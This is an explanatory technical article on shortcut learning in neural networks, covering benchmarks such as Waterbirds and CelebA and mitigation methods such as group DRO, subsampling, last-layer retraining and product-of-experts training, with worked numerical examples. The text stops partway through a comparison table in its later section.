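# Methods for mitigating shortcut learning in neural networks and what they assume

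## What a shortcut is and how reliance on it is measured

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model gets the right answers on its training data by a method that fails under different conditions. Training a neural network to classify pictures means adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to thousands of examples. The network can come to rely on anything in the pictures that improves the match. If most photographs of ducks show water, it may use the water to identify ducks. It may then score well on new photographs from the same collection but misclassify a duck on a lawn.

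In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases of this kind under the name most researchers now use. In one case, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's overall rate of the disease.

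### One case in numbers

The standard test bed is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the four combinations of bird and background, and the last column adds how a classifier that used only the background would do.

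| Combination | Training images | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% |

That classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images right, or 95.0%, while always predicting "landbird" would get 76.8% right. Despite this high accuracy, the classifier has learned nothing about birds, and it is wrong on every image in two of the four rows.

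In this table, the bird is the core feature, the one the designers want the model to use. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not reliably in deployment. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so each row is a group. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the background classifier.

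Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all examples, the loss being a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label. Write *n* for the number of examples, *n<sub>g</sub>* for the number in group *g*, and *L<sub>g</sub>* for the average loss within that group. Standard training then minimizes

average loss = Σ<sub>g</sub> (*n<sub>g</sub>* / *n*) · *L<sub>g</sub>*

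while someone who cares about the rare groups wants a low value of

worst-group loss = max<sub>g</sub> *L<sub>g</sub>*.

Landbirds on land account for 73% of the weight in average accuracy, and waterbirds on land, the smallest group, account for 1.2%. A model that classifies every waterbird on land correctly instead of incorrectly therefore raises its average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

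Real networks fall between the background classifier and the intended one. Sagawa and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a common image network, already trained on other pictures, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the standard way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. The average is only 2.3 points above what the background alone would give, but the 60% shows that the network had also learned something about birds.

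### Where the measurement can mislead

Training accuracy does not reveal reliance on a shortcut. The same network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A large network can memorize 56 unusual images without learning anything that helps it classify new ones like them.

"Average accuracy" also has two meanings for this dataset. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds (2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each), so the background classifier would score exactly 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead compute accuracy within each test group and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training data. The same classifier scores 95% by that method. Anyone comparing averages across papers needs to know which method each paper used.

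The baseline's worst-group accuracy also depends on when training stops. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what pure reliance on the background would give. Results therefore depend heavily on model selection, meaning the choice of settings and stopping point by performance on held-out validation data. A new method can look very good if it is compared with a baseline stopped at the wrong point.

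Measured accuracy is also noisy, because the group that matters most is usually the smallest. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced in the same way as its test set and has 133 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they generated the images, and they warn that a validation set in practice would probably be as skewed as the training data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds with a validation set skewed in this way, which has 13 waterbirds on land. Misclassifying one more of those images lowers the measured accuracy on that group by almost eight percentage points.

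Some researchers instead group examples by whether a rule based on the shortcut classifies them correctly. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call the examples this rule gets right bias-aligned and those it gets wrong bias-conflicting. By this definition, Waterbirds has 4,555 bias-aligned training images and 240 bias-conflicting ones. Nam, Cha and colleagues evaluate models on an unbiased test set, with equally many examples for every pairing of label and shortcut, and on its bias-conflicting examples alone. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting examples resembles worst-group accuracy but can be higher. A model with 90% accuracy on landbirds over water and 50% on waterbirds over land would get 70% on a bias-conflicting set with equal numbers of both, while its worst-group accuracy could be no higher than 50%.

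Worst-group accuracy has become the usual measure, and it reveals failures that averages hide, but it should be used with other metrics. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on twelve datasets and found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of a model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. In medical diagnosis, one of their examples, this would mean a model that misses fewer sick patients in the rare group but raises more false alarms.

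### Which feature is the shortcut?

Nothing in the training images shows that the background is the wrong feature to use. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this problem with the toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on an ordinary test set, which is drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A simple network trained on these images learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects could appear anywhere. Distinguishing the rules requires test data that differ systematically from the training data, and a person has to specify which rule was intended.

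Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues note in their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) that if the same pictures are classified by habitat, the background is the core feature and the bird is the shortcut. They also separate correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those created by data collection, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures. More careful sampling can remove the correlation with the signature, but waterbirds will still spend more time near water.

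The other large survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that does not truly predict it, where the attribute also appears in other classes. Steinmann and colleagues, who knew an earlier version, think this is too narrow because a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. The disagreement matters in practice because some methods work by giving more weight to bias-conflicting examples. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, there would be no such examples.

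Shortcut learning goes by many names, partly because different research communities discovered it independently. The most common alternative is "spurious correlation". Some papers use "Clever Hans", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Others refer to confounders or dataset bias. Shortcuts also hinder two broader goals, group robustness (doing well on every group) and domain generalization (doing well on data from new sources).

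### Simplicity bias

A network may use the background even when the bird also predicts the label. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to prefer solutions that are easier to learn. (Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which makes many small parameter changes that each lower the loss.) A stretch of blue at the bottom of the picture takes little computation to detect, whereas the difference between a gull and a crow lies in details of shape that vary with pose. Once the easy feature has brought the loss close to zero on most examples, learning the hard one can lower it only slightly further. In extreme cases, which experimenters have produced with constructed datasets, the network ignores the more complex feature altogether. But Steinmann and colleagues point out that networks also pick up a shortcut when it is the less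 noisy of the two features in the training data, and whether shortcuts are simpler than core features is disputed.

### The other datasets

Five more datasets recur in the literature, and they differ from Waterbirds in ways that affect what a result on them can show.

Two different datasets are called Colored MNIST, and both add colour to the handwritten digits of MNIST. In the version of Nam and colleagues, the task is to name the digit, and colour indicates the correct digit in 95% to 99.5% of the training images. In the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a network that reads every digit correctly would score only 75%. Colour, red or green, matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. A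 network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. Because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, even a network with no preference for simple features would learn to use it, so the low test score is not evidence of simplicity bias.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the shortcut is gender. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy after standard training. The shortcut works in one direction only, because hardly any of the men are blond but most of the women are not blond either. A classifier given only the gender would do best by always answering "not blond", which would be correct 85% of the time. The division into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples therefore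 fits CelebA poorly, although it fits Waterbirds well. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so the accuracy measured on them has a standard error of up to 3.7 percentage points.

In the language dataset MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence, because the people paid to write contradictions often used these words. About three quarters of the training examples with such a word are contradictions, but only 7% of the examples contain one. Yang and colleagues therefore list MultiNLI as a case of a rare attribute, not of a spurious correlation.

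HANS is a test set for models trained on MultiNLI. It targets a different shortcut, which annotating MultiNLI for negation words would not expose. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. They used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, and in half of the pairs this rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". On those pairs, four models that had done well on MultiNLI mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%.

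CivilComments is a dataset of comments on online articles, each labeled as toxic or not. It comes from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which supplied 450,000 comments annotated with the identities they mention. Researchers mostly use the variant in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), where the shortcut is a mention of any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. One comment can mention several identities, so the groups of comments that mention each identity overlap.

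### Two questions to ask of any method

Methods for mitigating shortcut learning can be usefully sorted by whether they assume that the simpler solution is the shortcut, and by what must be known about the shortcut beforehand.

For prior knowledge there is a rough scale, shown here with what each level would require for Waterbirds.

| What someone must supply | For Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Group labels on the training data | A note of the background for each of the 4,795 training images |
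| Group labels on validation data only | The same for the 1,199 validation images |
| A description or model of the shortcut | The statement that backgrounds mislead, or a second model that sees only backgrounds |
| Environment labels | Images sorted by, say, the place where someone took them |
| Unlabelled target data | Pictures from the place of use, without the names of the birds |
| Nothing | Only the training images and their bird labels |

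A group label is an annotation identifying the group an example belongs to. The second model in the third row is a bias model, which researchers build or train to rely on the shortcut and then use to correct the main model. An environment is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, in which the shortcut's link to the label has a particular strength. For example, the two training parts of the red-and-green Colored MNIST are environments. People can supply environment labels without knowing what the shortcut is, but they must know that something about it varies between subsets.

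The order is not strict. Sorting photographs by location may take no extra work if the camera recorded it, while unlabelled pictures from the place where the model will be used may not exist before it is deployed. Claims that a method belongs in the bottom row also need checking. *Just Train Twice* (2021) and the method of Nam and colleagues don't need group labels on the training data, but Yang and colleagues note that such methods have still relied on a validation set with group labels for model selection, which puts them in the second row in practice.

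Training data alone is not enough to distinguish a shortcut from a core feature, so a method that needs less information from the user must make an assumption to fill the gap. The most common assumption is that whatever the network learns most easily is the shortcut. Nam and colleagues describe this assumption as a form of human knowledge that takes less effort to provide. They defend it well. In their experiments, a spurious feature did damage only when it was easier to learn than the core feature, and otherwise standard training needed no correction. But someone still has to know which feature is easier to learn, because if it is the core feature, a method that discourages the network from using easy features will discourage it from using the correct one.

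## Methods that are told what the shortcut is

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists loose task definitions first among the reasons models learn shortcuts, and the obvious remedy is for the designers to say what they want. They know that the classifier should rely on the bird rather than the background, so they can annotate the backgrounds, write a rule that captures the shortcut, or collect some pictures in which the background suggests the wrong label. Training can then penalize reliance on that feature, whether it is simple or complex.

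An experiment that reverses the task supports this position. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained one network to name the bird in Waterbirds images and another to name the background. In each task the other feature was the shortcut, with a correlation of 95%. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% for birds and 77.4% for backgrounds, compared with 91.9% and 93.2% for networks trained on data without the correlation. A method that always suppresses the easier feature will suppress the core feature in one of these two tasks, whichever feature is easier to learn. Group labels avoid this problem because the four groups are the same in both tasks, and the designers' choice of label determines which feature is core.

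### Group DRO

The best-known method that uses group labels is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Distributionally robust optimization in general minimizes the worst loss over a set of conditions that the model might meet after training. If the set is very wide, the model has to prepare for conditions that will never occur. Sagawa and colleagues restrict it to mixtures of the known groups, in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture consists of the worst group alone. Training therefore looks for the parameters θ that achieve

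min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> *L<sub>g</sub>*(θ).

Every training image needs a group label for this. The finished model does not need one, since its only input is the picture.

Minimizing a maximum directly is awkward because the worst group can change from one step to the next. The algorithm instead keeps a weight *q<sub>g</sub>* for each group and alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the network:

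1. Take a training example (in practice a small batch) from group *g* and compute its loss.
2. Multiply *q<sub>g</sub>* by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, so that a group with a high loss gains weight.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient descent step on the network's parameters, scaled by *q<sub>g</sub>*.

This example uses invented losses to show how quickly the weights move. All four weights start at 0.25, η is 0.1, and each round updates every group once.

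| Group | Loss | Weight after 1 round | Weight after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Landbird on water | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The last column assumes that the losses stay constant. In real training, the network improves on waterbirds on land as their weight grows, so their loss falls and weight moves to whichever group then has the highest loss.

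An earlier algorithm for the same objective trained only on the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that the gradual version's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps if the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover them, but the gradual version worked well in the experiments and adds less than 5% to the running time.

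### Why the new objective is not enough

Group DRO minimizes the highest training loss of any group, but a large network can bring every group's loss close to zero by memorizing the rare examples. Reweighting the groups then has little effect. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the same as standard training, and gained less than a point on MultiNLI. Waterbirds was a partial exception, where group DRO reached 76.9% and standard training reached 60.0%.

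Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization, meaning measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. The first, an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty, adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. For Waterbirds, they raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0. The second, early stopping, ends training after a few passes through the data.

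Under the strong penalty, no network could fit all the training images, and the two objectives led to different trade-offs. Standard training fit the rare group poorly, with worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while group DRO reached 97.5% and 84.6%. The penalty seriously harmed standard training, which had scored 60.0% on the test images without it. Early stopping produced a similar contrast between the two objectives. On MultiNLI, where the network was the language model BERT, a stronger penalty did not help and only early stopping worked.

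Even a regularized network does worse on new images than on training images, and the drop is largest for small groups. On Waterbirds it was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the size of the group and *C* is a constant the user must choose. The best value for Waterbirds, *C* = 2, adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by three points. With *C* = 4 the correction was too large, and the network did worse on the large groups.

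These experiments used a validation set with group labels to choose the penalty, the stopping point and *C*. Group DRO therefore uses group labels both to train the model and to choose these settings.

### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler way to use the same labels is to balance the groups. Reweighting gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. Implementations usually do this by drawing examples from each group equally often. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Unlike the weights in group DRO, these weights are fixed in advance and do not depend on how hard a group is.

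Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some set of fixed weights can always replace group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. They show that this can fail for non-convex losses, using a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. One value of the parameter is a compromise with a worst loss of 0.6, but any weighted average of the two losses is lowest at one of two extreme values, where the worst loss is 1.0.

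Subsampling, an even cruder method, deletes examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 (4 × 56) of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) gave each method the same tuning budget on four datasets. Subsampling came within two points of group DRO on average and took about an eighth of the time per pass.

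Surprisingly, discarding 95% of the data works about as well as using all of it. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the reason with a toy problem. The label depends on a core feature, a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and 1,200 other inputs are pure noise. The shortcut's scale is four times the core feature's, so a model learns it faster. Under standard training, the model used the shortcut to classify the majority and the noise to memorize the exceptions. Subsampling removed the correlation between the shortcut and the label, and the model learned the core feature. Reweighting also worked, but only when training stopped at the right moment.

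Theory explains this for linear models. If some linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, unregularized logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear classifier) converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. Multiplying an example's weight by 62 does not move it, so reweighting has no effect in the long run, but deleting examples can move it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for these widest-margin linear classifiers, discarding data until the groups are equal lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails. Heavy tails mean that extreme examples are fairly common, so a large group contains more of them than a small one, and these examples determine the boundary.

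Deep networks followed the same pattern. When Idrissi and colleagues looked only at models with weak regularization and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by 1.5 for subsampling. Stopping early also makes reweighting resemble subsampling, because the network trains on every rare example many times but on only part of the majority. They estimated that their best reweighted model on CelebA had trained on 44% of the majority examples.

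Group DRO's one clear advantage is on MultiNLI, where it beat both kinds of balancing by more than eight points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there, because few of the examples contain negation words and subsampling discards much useful data to remove a mild correlation. They also conclude that if 224 images are enough, either the task is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining 4,571. The networks were pretrained on a large collection of other images, which surely helps.

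### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues go further and argue that many shortcuts can be corrected without changing how the network learns its features. In a classification network, all the layers before the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50). The final linear layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose that some features vary with the bird and others with the background. A final layer with large weights on the background features will misclassify waterbirds on land, but new weights would correct the mistake because the features also contain information about the bird.

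Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Take a small set of labelled examples in which all groups are equally large.
3. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to this set by logistic regression, leaving the features as they are.

For Waterbirds, the balanced set has about 500 images, far fewer than the number of features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add an ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty, which pushes many of the weights to exactly zero. Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% for the original network, 87.7% after refitting without the penalty, and 92.9% with it. They also repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune, and the result depends little on how good the original network was. One network's worst-group accuracy rose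 from 24.1% to 88.0% with a new final layer.

DFR assumes nothing about which feature is simpler, but it does assume that standard training has learned the core feature. To check this on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues tested trained networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained at 95% correlation between bird and background reached 93.7% accuracy on its worse class, almost as high as one trained only on grey backgrounds (95.5%). A network trained at 100% correlation, with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, reached 94%, although its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images was 38.4%. They also found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the two kinds of information seem to stay separate until the final layer.

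The Waterbirds results are inconclusive, however, because these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and fitted a final layer for Waterbirds, it reached 88.7% on the worst group, so most of the ability to tell the birds apart came from ImageNet. When they trained on Waterbirds from scratch, DFR reached only 53.9%, though 4,795 images are very few for learning features. CelebA is larger and supports the claim better, because DFR reached 85.0% without ImageNet and only 73.1% with ImageNet features alone.

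#### The experiment on paired images

A cleaner test uses images made of two small pictures, one above the other. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom picture comes from a pair of classes that is harder to tell apart: 7 or 9 in one dataset, coat or dress in another, and car or truck in a third. The bottom picture always determines the label, so it is the core feature. The top picture matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random initial weights, so nothing it learned could come from ImageNet.

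At 100% correlation the network scored 0% on the worst group. It classified by the digit at the top and got the mismatched pairs wrong. An earlier study of such images had stopped at this result and concluded that networks rely entirely on the simple feature. Kirichenko and colleagues then examined the features. They fitted a logistic regression to the output of the last convolutional layer, using a balanced set that included mismatched pairs, and measured how well it could recover the bottom half. They call this the decoded accuracy. (Blacking out the top half is a less reliable test, because a black square looks more like a 1 than a 0 and so still influences the answer.)

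At 95% and 99% correlation, decoded accuracy was high on all three datasets and almost matched that of a network trained without the shortcut. So one mismatched pair in a hundred was enough for the network to learn the core feature, even if its final layer used it poorly.

At 100% correlation, decoded accuracy was still high for the digits and the clothes but not for the cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a control, in which they trained a network on the top halves alone and then tried to decode the bottom halves. This control reached 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. At 100% correlation, only the digits did clearly better than the control, at 99%. The high accuracy for clothes may therefore reflect general-purpose detectors of strokes and edges, which any network trained on small pictures acquires.

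So standard training does learn core features as long as the training data contain some exceptions to the shortcut. When the data contain no exceptions, only one of three results shows that it does.

#### Limits of a new final layer

Retraining only the final layer can change how much weight a network gives its existing features, but it can't add new ones. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, while people classify by shape. On images whose shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its final layer on a version of ImageNet with the natural textures removed. Training the entire network on those images gives 81.4%.

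The source of the balanced set also matters. On CelebA, a set drawn from the training data, where group labels may already exist, gave 80.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88.3% for a set of held-out images. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the blond men out of the first stage and used them only to fit the final layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%. Memorization probably explains the difference. A network that has memorized a rare image can produce features that reveal its label, and a final layer fitted to those features learns little that applies to new images.

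### The product of experts

Group labels suit a shortcut with a few distinct values, such as land and water, but many shortcuts in language are matters of degree. HANS, for example, tests a shortcut based on word overlap, and two sentences can share all, most or few of their words. Building a small model whose only input is the shortcut is easier than dividing such examples into groups.

Three teams proposed this for language tasks in 2019, each starting with a bias model that a person had designed: He, Zha and Wang in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*; Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*; and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. To capture word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five inputs, including the share of the second sentence's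 words that also occur in the first. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a classifier that receives only the second sentence. Whether one sentence contradicts another depends on both, so a model that often gets the answer from one of them must be exploiting habits of the people who wrote the sentences.

The main model then trains in combination with the bias model. Write *b<sub>c</sub>* for the probability that the bias model gives to class *c*, and *p<sub>c</sub>* for the main model's. The product of experts multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

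combined probability of *c* = *p<sub>c</sub>* *b<sub>c</sub>* / Σ<sub>k</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* *b<sub>k</sub>*.

The training loss is the negative log of the combined probability of the true class, and its gradient updates only the main model. After training, the main model makes predictions without the bias model.

The effect is easiest to follow in the error signal, the size of the push that an example gives to the main model's score for the true class. In standard training this is one minus the probability that the model gives to that class. In a product of experts it is one minus the combined probability. Take two classes and a main model that is undecided, at 0.5:

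| Bias model's probability for the true class | Combined probability | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| No bias model | (0.5 from the main model alone) | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1 | 0.9 |

The second row might be a pair of sentences with the same words where the first entails the second. The bias model already predicts the right label, so the main model learns little from the pair. The last row might be the doctor and the actor from HANS, where the words are the same but there is no entailment. This pair affects the main model's training nine times as strongly. A main model that adopted the overlap rule would gain almost nothing on pairs like the one in the second row and lose heavily on pairs like the one from HANS. When the bias model gives every label equal probability, training proceeds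 as usual.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried multiplying each example's loss by (1 − *b*)<sup>2</sup>, where *b* is the bias model's probability for the true class. The factor would be 0.01 and 0.81 in the two cases above. It never exceeds 1, so it can only reduce an example's influence. When there are several known shortcuts, they build a bias model for each and multiply all the probabilities together.

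A product of experts can also use information that weighting does not. In one of Clark and colleagues' synthetic datasets, which had three classes, a marker before the second sentence named the correct class only 3% of the time, so the class it named could usually be ruled out. The bias model gave the true class a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so weights based on that probability were almost equal and helped little. On data without the correlation, accuracy was 70.4% with weighting and 77.3% with the product of experts, compared with 68.1% for standard training and 78.9% for a model trained on unbiased data.

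But neither approach helps if the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. If the bias model gave the true class a probability of 1 on every example, the error signal would be zero and the main model would learn nothing.

#### When the bias model is only sometimes reliable

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. It also ignores how common each class is, which Clark and colleagues accept for their datasets. They built a case where independence fails. One marker was a good guide to the label in most examples but random in a fifth of them, and a second marker at the end of the sentence identified the random ones. The bias model had access only to the first marker. The main model learned to use the second marker to detect when the bias model was unreliable. To cancel the bias model's contribution, it lowered its probability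 for the class that the first marker indicated. It still did this after the bias model was removed, giving that class an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give it a third.

Their remedy is to raise the bias model's probabilities to a power *g*(*x*) that the main model learns for each input. At *g* = 0 the bias model has no influence, and at *g* = 1 the formula is the ordinary product. On the same data, *g* went to zero whenever the second marker signalled that the first was unreliable, and the average probability for the indicated class was 34.5%. On real tasks, however, *g* sometimes went close to zero for nearly all inputs, which effectively switched the correction off. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this. Its strength needs tuning, and they report that they tuned it on the test set because they had no suitable validation data. The reported gains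 for that version are therefore somewhat optimistic.

#### Confidence regularization

The product of experts makes the main model learn less from every example that the shortcut solves. These examples make up most of the data, and they contain ordinary language that the model should learn from. Clark and colleagues concede that this effectively shrinks the training set, and they report that accuracy on ordinary test data usually falls.

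Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keep the examples and change the answers that the main model trains on. They first train a model of the same design in the standard way, called the teacher, and record its probabilities *t<sub>c</sub>* for every training example. Then they soften these according to the bias model's probability β for the true class:

new target for *c* = *t<sub>c</sub>*<sup>1−β</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *t<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1−β</sup>.

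The target equals the teacher's answer when β is 0 and approaches equal probabilities for all classes as β approaches 1. With two classes and a teacher that gives one of them a probability of 0.95, the target for that class is 0.93 when β is 0.1 and 0.57 when β is 0.9. The main model still learns from easy examples, but it learns to be unsure about them. The method adds nothing to tune, which matters when no validation data without the shortcut are available. In the paper's tests, it gained as much on HANS as the product of experts and largely avoided that method's drop in accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data.

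All these methods depend on a well-chosen bias model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues point out that a model that sees only the second sentence can use information that the task requires. The stronger the bias model, the more legitimate knowledge the main model has no incentive to learn. Designers cannot tell from the training data when the bias model is too strong.

### The objection from labels

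The main objection to these methods is that they work only for shortcuts somebody has noticed. Balancing bird pictures by background does not help if a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures with both backgrounds, because the signature predicts the label just as well after balancing. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can tolerate imperfectly specified groups, but the designers still need some idea of what the shortcut might be.

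Labels also cost money, but the benchmarks obscure this because their labels are easy to get. The makers of Waterbirds chose the backgrounds themselves, CelebA came with gender annotations, and a word search finds negations such as "nobody" in MultiNLI. In a hospital, someone would have to check the X-rays for metal tokens. Idrissi and colleagues see the cost of labelling every example as the reason to study methods that don't need group labels.

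Their own results suggest that labelling every example is unnecessary. With subsampling, using group labels in training raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 78.8%. When they removed the labels from the validation set and had to choose models by average accuracy, standard training did 15.6 points worse. A modest number of labels for model selection thus helped more than labels on the whole training set. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has such a validation set should also train on it, and their Waterbirds results show that it can be as small as 500 images.

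Those 500 images were easy to collect only because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced by design. In data as skewed as the training set, about one waterbird in twenty is on land and one landbird in twenty is on water. Finding 133 of each by annotating images at random would take roughly 5,300 annotations, more than the number of images in the training set. Designers who know the shortcut can get such images with less effort by photographing ducks on lawns or pasting birds onto the wrong backgrounds.

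## Methods that treat whatever is learned first as the shortcut

People can annotate only the shortcuts they have noticed, so another family of methods looks for signs of shortcuts in how networks learn. Proponents of these methods hold that a spurious feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. If so, a network will learn a harmful shortcut early in training, and a weak network may never learn the core feature. Most of the training examples that such a network misclassifies should then be bias-conflicting, and a second network can concentrate on them without group labels.

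These methods can cover shortcuts nobody has identified, because they only require a yes-or-no judgement about whether the unwanted feature is easier to learn than the intended one. For example, they could cover a photographer's signature in bird photos if networks learn to spot the signature more easily than the bird.

### The experiment in which target and shortcut trade places

Nam and colleagues tested the idea on their version of Colored MNIST, in which the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the colour. They repeated the experiment on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of damage, such as snow or pixelation. Each kind of object usually has the same kind of damage. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the two features are unrelated.

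| Target | Shortcut | Training data without the correlation | Training data with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Object | Damage | 80.0% | 22.7% |
| Damage | Object | 99.6% | 98.3% |

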